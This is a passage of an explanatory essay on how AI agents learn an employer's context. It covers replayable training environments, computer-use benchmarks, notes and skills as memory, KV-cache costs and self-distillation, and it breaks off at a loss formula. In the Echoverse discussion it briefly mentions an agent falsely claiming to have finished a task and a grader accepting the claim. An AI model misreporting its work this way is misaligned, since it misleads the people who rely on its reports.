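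According to *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026), the knowledge that agents need is scattered across documents written for people. Companies often put instructions into each agent separately, but then people update some copies of a rule and forget others, and two agents can interpret the same rule differently. The paper proposes one shared store for the whole company and describes a trial implementation. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) points out that many large companies already have something similar in their libraries of process descriptions. These libraries include old versions, which can explain a business practice that is still in use after the computer system it came from is gone.

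These papers argue convincingly that agents need such information, but there is little evidence of how much it improves their work. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks don't separate the effect of missing context from those of poor planning and limited tools, and that none isolates how much an agent improves as it repeats the same company's work. Until researchers run the same agent on the same month's work with and without the company's records, the studies of people remain the better guide.

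### Three kinds of organisational context

The cases of the surgeons and the support agents suggest that there are several kinds of organisational context. They can be sorted by how a newcomer could learn them: by reading, by asking, or only by acting and seeing what happens. The bookkeeper at the building firm needs all three, and each poses a different problem for AI.

**Documented context** is already in the firm's files. The contract with each supplier gives its payment terms, last year's accounts show how the previous bookkeeper treated retentions, and the ledger shows that the timber supplier's second invoice never led to a second payment. A person might take weeks to notice the invoice pattern because she would not read three years of entries before starting, whereas an AI system could read them all on its first morning. Training in advance can teach a model to look for such patterns,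 but the firm still has to give it access to the files. Old instructions are a risk because an agent that finds two contradictory procedures has to work out which one people follow now.

Amodei's argument about reading is strongest for this part of a job, and weaker wherever people settle important matters in conversation.

**Context available by asking** is knowledge that someone has in their head and can explain. The ledger shows that the firm books van repairs as maintenance, but only the owner can explain that this goes back to a quarrel with the tax office. He may never have written that down, and may prefer not to. A new bookkeeper learns the reason by noticing something odd and asking about it at a good moment. Training environments could teach this habit too, if they included simulated owners who get irritated by needless questions.

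Training in advance can teach a system only the habit of asking. The answer has to come from the real owner after the system has started work, and the system has to remember it. Otherwise, the owner has to repeat it every session. Agent memory could prevent this with a one-line note. The remaining obstacles are that people may not have the patience to answer, or may not want to tell a machine about something like an old dispute with the tax authorities.

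**Context learned only from consequences** is knowledge that nobody at the firm has yet. Suppose a property developer always pays two months late, and the previous bookkeeper never dared to press him. Nobody knows whether a stern letter would get him to pay or lose the customer. The new bookkeeper sends one, and the developer pays within a week. She has learned something she couldn't have found in the files or heard from a colleague. The same letter might go badly with another customer.

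Training in advance, or pooled records from other firms, can give a system a sensible first guess about such letters, but the system, like a person, has to learn from one or two cases how this developer reacts.

Once somebody writes down that the developer pays after a firm letter, the lesson becomes documented context for the next bookkeeper. Tacit knowledge, such as how to judge from a customer's tone on the phone how firm the next letter should be, is harder to pass on. The support agents' assistant shows that software can learn some of this from examples, but it had thousands of recorded conversations, and the bookkeeper has perhaps a dozen customers who pay late.

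Jobs differ in how much of the required knowledge can be learned only through experience. Programmers can read most of their context, while a surgical team's unspoken coordination comes mainly from operating together. None of the economic studies measured this share, so it remains unknown for most occupations, including bookkeeping.

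## Whether training in many environments prepares a model for unfamiliar work

The Mechanize founders expect practice in thousands of environments to prepare a model to work at a building firm it has never seen. Patel agrees that such practice helps, but he argued in June 2026 that it is likely to fall short because developers can build environments for only some kinds of work.

### Checkable tasks and replayable tasks

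A task is *checkable* if a program or a person can reliably tell whether an attempt succeeded. Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that being replayable, which he calls "grindable", matters just as much, because models learn so little from each attempt in training.

Programming tasks are easy to copy and check. A developer can put a software repository with a missing feature in a container, start a thousand identical copies and run the same tests on every result.

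Tasks on live websites can have checkable results, such as whether an online order exists, but they are hard to repeat for training. A thousand agents cannot go through the same checkout at Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues list more problems in *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research project. Listings expire and designers change pages, so the same instruction can mean something different later in training. The developer cannot see the site's database, so a second model has to judge success from screenshots, and it may accept an agent's false claim to have finished. Mistakes also affect real people and accounts.

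Building a company or winning a court case can't be replayed or usefully checked. A trial's verdict may come years later, and it is one result for hundreds of decisions about witnesses, documents and arguments. Nobody can rerun the trial with one question changed to see whether that question mattered. Patel asked what environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. For work like this, a model must either learn from very few real attempts or apply skills it learned elsewhere.

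Much office work lies between these extremes. An AI developer can rerun an invented firm's month-end close as often as it likes. It can also simulate the property developer who pays two months late, but the model then learns how the simulation responds to a stern letter, which may differ from how a real customer would.

### Using a computer as the test case

Patel tested his idea on *computer use*, in which an agent operates ordinary programs and websites through the screen. He found it strange that progress had been much slower there than in programming and mathematics, even though its results are so easy to check. He thought an underrated reason was that the tasks are hard to replay. He also mentioned that pre-training includes less high-quality visual data and that an hour of video takes about a million tokens.

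Whether progress has been slow depends on the length of the task. Tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark, which Amodei cited, typically take a person about two minutes. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 86.0 percent of the tasks in the current version, and the best specialised system had completed 90.2 percent, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, had already released a harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), in June. It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a tutorial, operate an old reimbursement website, work out the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and find an employee's details in an earlier report. A new email changes the task halfway through, and the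 agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

The benchmark has two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and each task has about 27. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that the agent passes. Full completion can be much lower than the partial score, because a single failed checkpoint keeps a task from counting as complete. An agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, would fully complete only 44 percent of tasks.

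In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a full-completion score of 20.6 percent and a partial score of 54.8 percent. By November, Claude Opus 5 had scored 44.33 and 77.67 percent on the leaderboard in *OSWorld 2.0*, published by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped with the benchmark. But the leaderboard also lists the same model at the same effort setting with only 31.43 percent full completion. Steel.dev, which tracks the same results, warns that they mix different releases of the benchmark, different step limits and companies' tests of their own models. On these figures, full completion rose to about 1.5 to 2.2 times its June level in five months. Google's figure of 69.2 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, reported in Mynavi News' *Google、新AIモデル「Gemini 4 Argon」発表。コーディングや長時間タスクを強化* (2026), is probably a partial score, since no full-completion result on the leaderboard comes close to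 it.

XLANG Lab found that agents handled individual clicks and pieces of code well. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. Varied practice is supposed to teach the habits that prevent these failures, and a system would need those habits to learn how the building firm works. By mid-2026, training had made agents much better at operating software than at finding out what they did not know.

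### Building copies of the applications

Patel expected computer use to improve a great deal once AI could write faithful copies of common applications. Pandya and colleagues tried something close to this. AI coding agents, supervised by humans, built working imitations of ten kinds of application, including email, banking, team chat and holiday lettings. The researchers control the database behind each one, so every attempt gets its own copy and the grader can check what changed. Two more environments train one skill each, choosing a date and filtering a list, on controls of many designs.

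GPT-5.4 worked through the tasks, and the researchers trained a model with 9 billion weights to imitate 21,009 of its successful attempts. The percentages of tasks completed before and after this training show how far the gains carried over:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 tests in the built environments | 36.5 | 67.1 |
| Date controls of familiar designs | 60.0 | 87.2 |
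| Date controls of unfamiliar designs | 34.0 | 52.0 |
| List filters of familiar designs | 76.0 | 87.0 |
| List filters of unfamiliar designs | 62.8 | 84.1 |
| Live websites, WebVoyager benchmark | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| Live websites, Online-Mind2Web benchmark | 40.5 | 43.4 |

The gains carried over well to unfamiliar filters, less well to unfamiliar date controls and only slightly to live websites. Pandya and colleagues expected the last result because the live benchmarks mostly involve looking things up on public pages, while their environments train work behind a login, such as sending messages and making payments. The live tests are therefore a poor measure of the skills the training targeted. Tests on real work accounts would be better, but they would bring back all the problems that led them to build copies.

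These results come from training by imitation. In a smaller experiment, reinforcement learning in five of the environments raised the score on 125 new tasks from 58.8 to 68.0 percent. Those tasks came from the same five environments, so the result shows that the copies are useful for training, but not whether the gains transfer to a new environment.

Two other findings support the Mechanize founders' emphasis on variety. Increasing the training data from 6,400 to about 20,000 attempts in the same environments barely changed the results on one live benchmark and lowered them on the other. Adding environments kept raising the average score in the built environments and the WebVoyager score. But poor copies can do harm. When the researchers trained a model on short, simple tasks in a shallow imitation of a recipe website, its score on the live site fell from 80 to 75 percent, while a more faithful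 version raised it to 85 percent. (These tests covered only a few dozen tasks.)

The copies also needed repairs. In the holiday-lettings site, the control for the number of guests silently failed, so agents could not complete about half of the bookings that depended on it. Training on this fault would have taught the model to avoid a control that works elsewhere. Still, if AI agents can build and repair these copies, replaying is no longer much of an obstacle for everyday software. The copies don't help with an election or a court case, where the difficulty is how people will react.

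### Learning an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3*, a set of games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests more directly whether a model can learn something new. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of small turn-based games, made by human designers, with no instructions or stated goals. The player has to try things to work out the rules and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize keeps some of them hidden so that developers cannot train models on them.

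By ARC Prize's own count, no leading model reached 1 percent at the launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard *harness* and 99.9 percent with another, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the program that connects the model to the game and controls what it can see of its earlier moves. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compresses long sessions. At the effort setting that produced 62.7 percent with the standard harness, Astra scored 98.6 percent with the Provider Adapter.

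OpenAI had already drawn attention to this difference in July, when its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and compressing long sessions had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the complaint that rival developers cannot use the Provider Adapter. The standard score is therefore fairer for comparing companies. But the higher score is more relevant to whether a model with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar world within a session, since a company that deployed the model could also keep its reasoning.

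Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and planned its moves from them. This is strong evidence that a model can work out something new without any change to its weights, but weaker evidence that training in many environments produced the ability. Astra could not have memorised the answers because the games were hidden, but it may have practised on other small games with unknown rules, and pre-training or better general reasoning may also have contributed.

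According to Live Science, ARC Prize itself cautioned that these closed puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world. In a game, the same move in the same position always has the same result, which the player sees immediately. At the building firm, a stern letter might work on a customer in March and offend him in April, after his own client goes bankrupt. Nothing on the screen explains the quarrel with the tax office, and an experiment with the wrong supplier could delay a building site. Astra's result shows that an agent can learn the rules of a system it can freely experiment with, which applies much better to a new accounting program than to the people who use it.

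### Training a model to learn from one task to the next

Most reinforcement learning scores each task separately, so the model gets no credit for discovering something that would help with the next one. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi et al., 2026), a project led by the Chinese company Alibaba, instead treats a series of tasks in the same environment as a single rollout. After each task, the model rewrites a short hint about the environment, and this hint becomes part of its instructions for the next task.

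Each attempt then gets credit for its own result and for the results of later tasks. Suppose a model fails the first of four tasks because it is trying out the controls, writes down what it learned and completes the other three. The first attempt gets the average of 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is 0.75. In another rollout, the model completes the first task by luck, learns nothing and fails the rest, so its first attempt gets 0.25. Of these two first attempts, ordinary reinforcement learning would reward only the lucky one, while this method gives more credit to the exploratory one.

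One environment was a version of FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. Four buttons move the player up, down, left and right, but each new environment assigns them differently, and the model has to press them to learn which is which. Training raised the success rate of a model with 8 billion weights from about 18 to 45 percent on the first task in a series, which it started without a hint, and from 28 to 76 percent on the fourth. Experience from the first three tasks therefore raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points before training and 31 afterwards.

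The researchers also trained a model with 27 billion weights in simulated science and engineering environments. In tests of the same kind, it did much better than a newer model of the same size and almost as well as Qwen3.8-Max, a leading model from the same company.

These results weaken Patel's December dilemma, because here training in advance teaches a model to learn on the job. The Mechanize founders predicted something similar. But the environments are simple, a one-line hint is enough to record which button does what, and each task ends with a clear success or failure. Chen and colleagues found signs that the skill carries over to other kinds of environment, but they left open whether practice in games would help an assistant learn about a particular user or help a programming agent maintain a repository for months.

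### From short practice to long work

AI systems still score low on simulated professional work. In Snorkel AI's collection of benchmarks, the best system passed 18.4 percent of tasks in revenue operations, 25.1 percent in finance, 30.5 percent in insurance underwriting and 46.0 percent in law. These figures do not show that models do worse in fields that are hard to replay, because the best system passed only 16.6 percent of tasks in a test of changes to open-source software, which is very easy to replay. Test designers choose tasks that are hard for current systems, so low scores partly reflect that choice. All of these tests are simulations that a developer can reset, so they offer little evidence about running a business with real customers and money.

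Amodei had told Patel that models trained on short contexts may do worse with long ones. In June, Patel read this as a hint that practice on short tasks might not prepare models for long tasks. He asked how practice on office tasks could then prepare a model to build a business as well as Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, did. He added that he might be reading too much into the remark.

Amodei was probably describing a problem with long contexts rather than long tasks. A model that has never trained with 800,000 tokens in its window may not have learned to find a detail near the beginning. That is a narrower problem than being unable to plan for months, and an agent can do a long task in short contexts if it summarises as it goes. Amodei also expected training on longer contexts to solve the problem.

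Patel's worry doesn't depend on this remark, though. On the longest tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, even the best agents' full completion rate falls close to zero, however many steps they are allowed. This could mean that skill at short tasks does not carry over to long ones, but longer tasks also have more places to go wrong. The imaginary agent that passes 97 percent of checkpoints would complete 44 percent of tasks with 27 checkpoints and only about 5 percent of tasks with 100, with no drop in reliability at each step. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to measure whether agents make more errors per step as a task goes on.

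Amodei's remedy also brings back the problem of replaying, because training on long contexts requires long tasks that the developer can reset. At the earlier estimate of 20 million tokens for six months of reading, 64 rollouts of one six-month task would use about 1.3 billion tokens. A laboratory could afford that for some large software projects, where it can run tests at the end to check the result. For six months at the building firm, it would also have to simulate the owner, suppliers and late-paying customers accurately enough that what the model learned about them would apply to real people.

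## How far notes and long context can replace changes to the model

Suppose the building firm's AI bookkeeper has charged a garage bill to maintenance, although the firm's insurer was paying it. The owner corrects it by explaining that van repairs count as maintenance unless the insurer pays. The model's weights are fixed, so the correction has to be stored outside them until the next such bill arrives, perhaps five months later.

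Developers have four main ways to keep what an agent learns on the job. They can leave it in the context window, rely on a summary the model writes when the window fills, store it as a note the agent can search for, or write it into a reusable procedure, called a *skill*.

### How one correction can get lost

While the correction is in the context window, the model has the owner's exact words and the bill that prompted them, which is the most accurate record it will ever have. But by the time the next insured repair comes in, the model may have read several hundred thousand tokens of invoices and emails, and the correction is one sentence among them. Most earlier ledger entries list van repairs under maintenance, and the model may follow that pattern instead of the correction.

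An agent that continues from a summary once its context window fills has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. The owner's sentence can naturally be shortened to "Van repairs are maintenance", which removes the exception, and a model that starts from this summary has no sign that anything is missing. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a measurement by Zahn and Chana in which such summarising lost 60 percent of the facts and silently dropped restrictions on the agent's behaviour. Even small losses add up. If each summary kept 95 percent of the owner's corrections and the losses were independent, about 36 percent would be left after 20 summaries.

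A stored note avoids repeated summarising because the agent writes it once and leaves it on disk, but it can be hard to find again. Search software typically turns every note and every query into a list of numbers and returns the notes whose numbers are closest to the query's. If the garage's invoice says only "Transit, nearside door, respray", the search may not return a note about van repairs. The agent may not search at all, since nothing about the invoice looks unusual.

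A skill is a file of instructions for a recurring job, such as posting a supplier's invoice, often with small programs attached. The agent loads the whole file when the job comes up, so it sees the owner's exception even if the invoice mentions neither vans nor insurers. But every edit to the file affects every invoice. If the agent later shortens the skill or rewrites it after a different mistake, it may drop the exception or extend it to hired diggers, which the owner never meant it to cover.

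### The cost of keeping everything in context

The simplest way to avoid these losses would be a window so large that the agent never had to summarise anything. In his 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that windows cannot keep growing indefinitely. A model stores values for everything it has read in what is called the *KV cache*. In Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, the cache grows by 320 KB per token.

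Patel compares the bits the model stores for each token in its cache with the bits it stores for each token of training data. The model's 70 billion weights take 16 bits each, or 1.12 trillion bits in total, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 0.075 bits per training token. A token in the cache takes about 2.6 million bits, or 35 million times as much.

An agent that reads 100,000 tokens on each of 125 working days, roughly six months, would read 12.5 million tokens. At 320 KB per token, the cache would take 4 TB, nearly 30 times the 140 GB of the model's weights. A laboratory can serve many customers from one copy of the weights, but this cache would be useful to only one building firm. If the agent learned by watching a screen, 1,000 hours would come to a billion tokens at Patel's estimate of a million tokens per hour of video, and the cache would take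 320 TB.

The ratio of 35 million compares storage, though, and is a poor measure of how much the model has learned. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Nearly all of the 2.6 million bits stored per token are working values that let the model use the token quickly. As plain text, the agent's six months of reading would take up about 50 MB. Keeping all of it ready for use at once takes 4 TB.

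Engineers can reduce the memory a long cache needs. Storing each value in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut 4 TB to 1 TB, and a design that kept a tenth as much per token would need 400 GB. *Sparse attention*, in which the model uses only part of the cache for each new token, mainly saves computing. It saves memory only if the system also discards the rest or moves it to slower storage. Other methods replace a long stretch of cache with far fewer values. All of these make longer sessions more practical, but any method that discards information can lose the insurer exception, just as a summary can.

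Patel also thinks that perfect recall is the wrong aim. He argues that compressing what they learn helps people to generalise, while the few who can recall random tables of numbers years later struggle with abstraction and metaphor. This is a fair objection to an ever-growing cache, but not to good notes, which are already compressed. The owner's one-sentence rule, for example, condenses a conversation about a garage bill.

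### Whether stored corrections help

Tablan and colleagues tested notes under nearly ideal conditions. Their agent works for a simulated bank, with GPT-5.2 playing the customer. The agent has to search about 700 policy documents for the rules that apply and then change the right records in a database. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times, starting a new conversation each time.

The researchers compared three versions. The first could search the policies but kept nothing between attempts. The second was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a lesson. The third also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, and turned it into a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In a further experiment, each model used notes the other had written from corrections. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

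| Model | No notes | Notes from verdicts | Notes from corrections | The other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 10.3 | 17.0 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | not tested | 39.7 | 31.4 |

On the first attempt, when the store held little or nothing useful, the versions did about equally well. By the fourth attempt, Sonnet 5 with corrections solved 48 of the 97 tasks, up from 26. Since the weights never changed, the notes must have produced the improvement.

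The gap between verdicts and corrections matters for Patel's idea of a weekly thumbs up or down. Without notes, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. With corrections it solved 22 of these at least once, and with verdicts only 5. An agent that learns only that it failed can note what to avoid, but it still has to find the right action. An agent that learns from notes therefore gains much more from an owner who explains about the insurer than from one who only marks the month's books as wrong.

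Tests in which models used each other's notes support the claim that written memory can remain useful after the model that wrote it is replaced. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet 5's notes than with its own, and Sonnet 5 gained from notes written by a much weaker model.

Each task came up four times, however, and the corrections were always right, which no employer can promise. The notes also didn't help with new tasks. The agent attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by the later tasks it had notes from most of the others, but its first attempts went no better than without notes. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. Storing a rule didn't guarantee success either. After solving a task, Mistral Large with corrections solved it again on the next attempt only 65 percent of the time. Tablan and colleagues work for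 a company that makes the memory system they tested.

### What happens when the work changes

A bookkeeper's work changes from week to week, and notes from one kind of work can get in the way of another. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, tested this in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*. They gave an agent using Gemini 3.6 Flash tasks in blocks of 50, each block containing one kind of task, such as querying a database. The agent was told whether it had succeeded after each task, but not when the kind of task changed. At every change, the researchers tested its current notes and instructions on separate tasks of every kind.

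The gains were small. The average success rate over four such series was 62.0 percent without any learning. By the end, GEPA, which rewrites part of the agent's standing instructions, had added 3.7 percentage points. ReasoningBank, which retrieves stored lessons, had added 2.5, and Meta-Harness, which can edit all the agent's files and its control code, had added 1.4. GEPA learned the most within each block and also lost the most afterwards.

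In one series of tasks, later changes to an agent's instructions reversed most of an earlier correction. All the requests used the same software tools. In the first block, requests lacked some necessary information, and the agent was supposed to ask for it. At the start, it asked in only about 4 to 6 percent of cases. GEPA, which rewrites the agent's instructions, raised this to 29.8 percent, and success rose by 15.5 points. In the next block, every request was complete and an unnecessary question counted as a mistake, so GEPA rewrote the instructions to tell the agent to act without asking. When the researchers tested incomplete requests again, the agent asked in 11.2 percent of cases and had lost 13 of the 15.5 points.

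The single sentence "Ask if something is missing, and otherwise go ahead" would have covered both blocks. But the method revised its instructions using only the latest kind of task, so it replaced one half of this rule with the other. An AI bookkeeper could overwrite the owner's exception in the same way after a few months of ordinary van repairs.

ReasoningBank had the opposite difficulty. It kept the old lessons, but it retrieved the one whose original request looked most like the new request, and complete and incomplete requests looked alike. By the end of the series, it was retrieving a lesson from the complete requests for 52 percent of the incomplete ones. A stricter similarity cut-off would not have helped, because requests of different kinds resembled each other as closely as requests of the same kind. The same could happen with two garage bills for the same van if only an email shows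 that the insurer is paying one of them.

Lack of space did not cause these losses. In another series, when a new kind of work began, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice (3,386 characters) into one (1,034 characters), and its gain on one of the databases disappeared. All seven sections would have filled less than a thousandth of a one-million-token window. When the researchers mixed four kinds of work, as an ordinary office does, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9. When the kinds of work had little in common, GEPA sometimes added new sections, left the old ones alone and forgot nothing. Better editing could therefore prevent much of this forgetting.

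### Skills and longer assignments

*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a system that edits its skills more carefully. After a failure, the system identifies the skill most responsible, rewrites that skill's files and tests the new version on an invented case. If the test fails, it restores the old version. If a skill keeps failing, it writes a new one. A small model, which the researchers trained to predict which skill will work, chooses the skill for each task, because similar wording between a task and a skill is a poor guide.

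The researchers compared this with a version that retrieved skills and collected feedback but never rewrote anything. Both versions used Gemini 3.1 Flash. On GAIA, a set of varied questions that require web searches and other tools, rewriting raised the share of new questions answered correctly from 52.3 to 66.0 percent, or about nine more correct answers out of 65. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, it raised the score from 17.9 to 38.7 percent on 342 new questions.

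The two results differ in how often the agent could reuse what it had learned. On GAIA, the agent reached 91.6 percent on the practice questions after repeated attempts, but it never used most of the improved skills in the test because no test question was similar enough. Humanity's Last Exam groups its questions by subject, and the agent often used a skill from one biology question on another. The method should therefore suit a month-end close, which recurs in much the same form, better than a dispute with a new subcontractor, which may resemble nothing in the library.

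The assignments in *Continual Learning Exam* are more like a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in which later work draws on earlier work. In one, a chip engineer lists the bug fixes that affect her company's processor, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt a fix, get security approval and write a warning to customers. The agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items, before it receives the next assignment.

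Seventeen combinations of model and agent software worked through all the tasks with fixed weights, but with their notes and skills available throughout. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 42.2 percent of the 600 assignments. In a separate run, agents received a hint about which part of the work was wrong and one more chance after each failure. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 then completed 47.7 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained more, rising from 27.0 to 40.2 percent. Because agents received the hint and the extra chance together, these gains do not measure what they remembered from earlier tasks. The researchers note that measuring this would require a comparison with agents whose notes were erased before each task, which they did not run.

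Without hints, Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 79 percent of tasks and all five in only 20 percent. This may look like an agent that loses track as the work goes on, but most of the fall comes from multiplying chances. Of the tasks in which it reached the second assignment, it passed that assignment in 62 percent, and the figures for the third, fourth and fifth were 76, 67 and 80 percent. (The harder tasks had dropped out by then, so these figures may flatter it.)

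A fixed model's results depend a lot on the software around it. Averaged over the same six models with hints, the agent program Hermes-Agent completed 28.2 percent of assignments, while another, OpenClaw, completed 16.8 percent. The two programs differ in more than memory, so memory may not account for the whole gap.

### What changes to the weights added

To find out whether notes fall short, researchers have to compare them with training on the same material. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* did this with Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion weights. The model learned three unrelated skills in turn, with 500 examples of each: using software tools, answering questions about financial reports, and biology. The paper compared eight methods, two of which, GEPA and ACE, changed only text. ACE keeps a written playbook and edits it entry by entry.

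GEPA improved the model's finance score by almost 40 percent, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. ACE was a little steadier but also declined at that stage. Two methods that replace long context with compact stored values or temporary weight changes forgot less but learned almost nothing new. Only one method, a form of self-distillation in which the model's previous version acts as the teacher for the next, finished with all three skills at or above their starting level.

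This is the clearest result in favour of changing the weights, but the researchers carried one prompt or playbook through all three stages. A developer could instead keep a separate prompt for each skill and load the right one. The system would then have to recognise which skill a task needs, which is easy when the choice is between biology and finance but hard when it is between two garage bills.

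Training did much worse when facts changed. The researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, then tested the model on facts that had changed and facts that had not. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The self-distillation method that had preserved all three skills fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15 on the unchanged facts. Every weight-changing method except GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, gained on one set of facts while losing on the other. GRPO's average gain on the changed facts was only 1.6 points.

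These results all come from one small model, and larger models may write and follow notes much better. The training methods also had hundreds of examples per stage, while the owner gave the bookkeeper one sentence.

### Facts, procedures and judgement

Notes are already a better way to store facts about one employer than changing the model. A note takes effect in the next session, the owner can read and correct it, and it doesn't disturb the model's other knowledge. The agent still has to find it at the right moment, so a note about an exception should specify what to check. "Before posting a garage bill, check whether the insurer is paying" is easier to use than a record of the owner's original complaint.

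Written skills work well for procedures that recur in a recognisable form. Their worst failures in these tests came from careless rewriting and poor retrieval, which better software and better models can fix. But instructions help only a model that can carry them out. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested models in a simulated Gmail on chains of linked steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A written playbook raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. The 8-billion-weight model could not complete any chain longer than one step until the researchers trained it on a stronger agent's successful attempts. It then completed 40.0 percent of the three-step chains. The researchers did not try the playbook on the smaller model, so the result shows that training can supply a missing ability, but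 not that notes would have failed.

The evidence is thinnest for judgement and perceptual skill, such as telling how firm a letter to a late payer should be, or which podcast clip listeners will enjoy. Patel uses his saxophone analogy to argue that an AI cannot build up new skills by passing itself notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives a possible reason, which is that learning in context probably only recombines and adapts representations the model already has. If so, examples in a note could help a model apply a distinction it can already make, but not learn a new one.

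*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* comes closest to testing this, with an experiment on company reports. The model read annual filings and predicted whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Any single filing gives only a faint signal. The model trained on the filings from 2015 to 2020 in order. With GEPA, which wrote general advice about financial analysis, predictions for later years got worse. Self-distillation reached about 62 percent accuracy on later years but stayed near 50 percent, no better than guessing, on the years it had already seen.

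That pattern is strange for a model that has learned to judge filings. It could also arise if the model had come to favour one answer that happened to be right more often in the later years. The researchers also found that the simple rule of concentrating on the relevant sections of a filing could make a profit, but GEPA failed to write it. In this case, a note could have held some of the missing judgement.

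## How a model's weights could be updated from its own work

Notes may not capture everything the AI bookkeeper learns, such as a sense of how firmly to word the next letter to a late payer. A developer could try to put that skill into the weights by training the model on its own work at the building firm. Four obstacles make this harder than training before release.

One workplace supplies few examples. Cursor's autocomplete model, by contrast, learns from hundreds of millions of requests a day.

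Each task also happens only once. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, so the model would learn nothing from a single attempt at the firm's March close. The developer needs an algorithm that works with one attempt per task.

Catastrophic forgetting is another obstacle. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 7 billion weights three skills in turn: answering chemistry questions, calling software tools and clinical reasoning. With *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples, the model quickly got worse at each skill once training moved on to the next.

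Separate weights for each customer are also expensive, since a private copy of a 140 GB model would sit idle whenever the building firm had no work for it. Developers can avoid this by training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a small adapter might consist of two strips of 4,096 by 8, which is 0.4 percent as many numbers. At that ratio, an adapter for the 140 GB model would take up about half a gigabyte, and a server could load it when the firm's work arrived. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) notes that adapters learn less than full fine-tuning but also forget less.

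### Why the day's record is a poor lesson

The simplest method would be to train the model every night to predict that day's transcript, as pre-training does with web text. Suppose the bookkeeper reads and writes 100,000 tokens in a day, and the owner's rule about insured van repairs takes up 20 of them. The rule would then make up 0.02 percent of the training text. The rest would train the model to predict invoice numbers, email footers and its own mistaken entry, making it more likely to repeat the mistake. Patel's objection to perfect recall applies here too.

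Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model can learn little from training on raw text. They trained a model to predict about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its pre-training. It then answered only 9 percent of questions about the articles with every detail right. After supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same articles, it reached 80 percent. This training set was about five times as long as the articles, which may explain part of the difference.

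### A better-informed copy as the teacher

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each next token. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the two are the same model, and the teacher differs mainly in what its context window contains. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself. After a session in which the owner explained about insured repairs, the training would go like this:

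1. The training program gives the student a task without the session's context, such as a garage bill and an email in which the insurer agrees to pay. The student writes an attempt.
2. The program gives the teacher the same task together with the session's context, including the owner's correction. The teacher then reads the student's attempt one token at a time. It writes nothing, but at each position the program records the probability it gives to every possible next token.
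3. The program compares these probabilities with the student's at the same positions.
4. It adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the gap, then repeats the process with other tasks.

The quantity that the program reduces, called the *loss*, is

*L*(θ) = E [ Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) × ln( *p*ₜ(*v*) / *q*ₜ(*v*) ) ]

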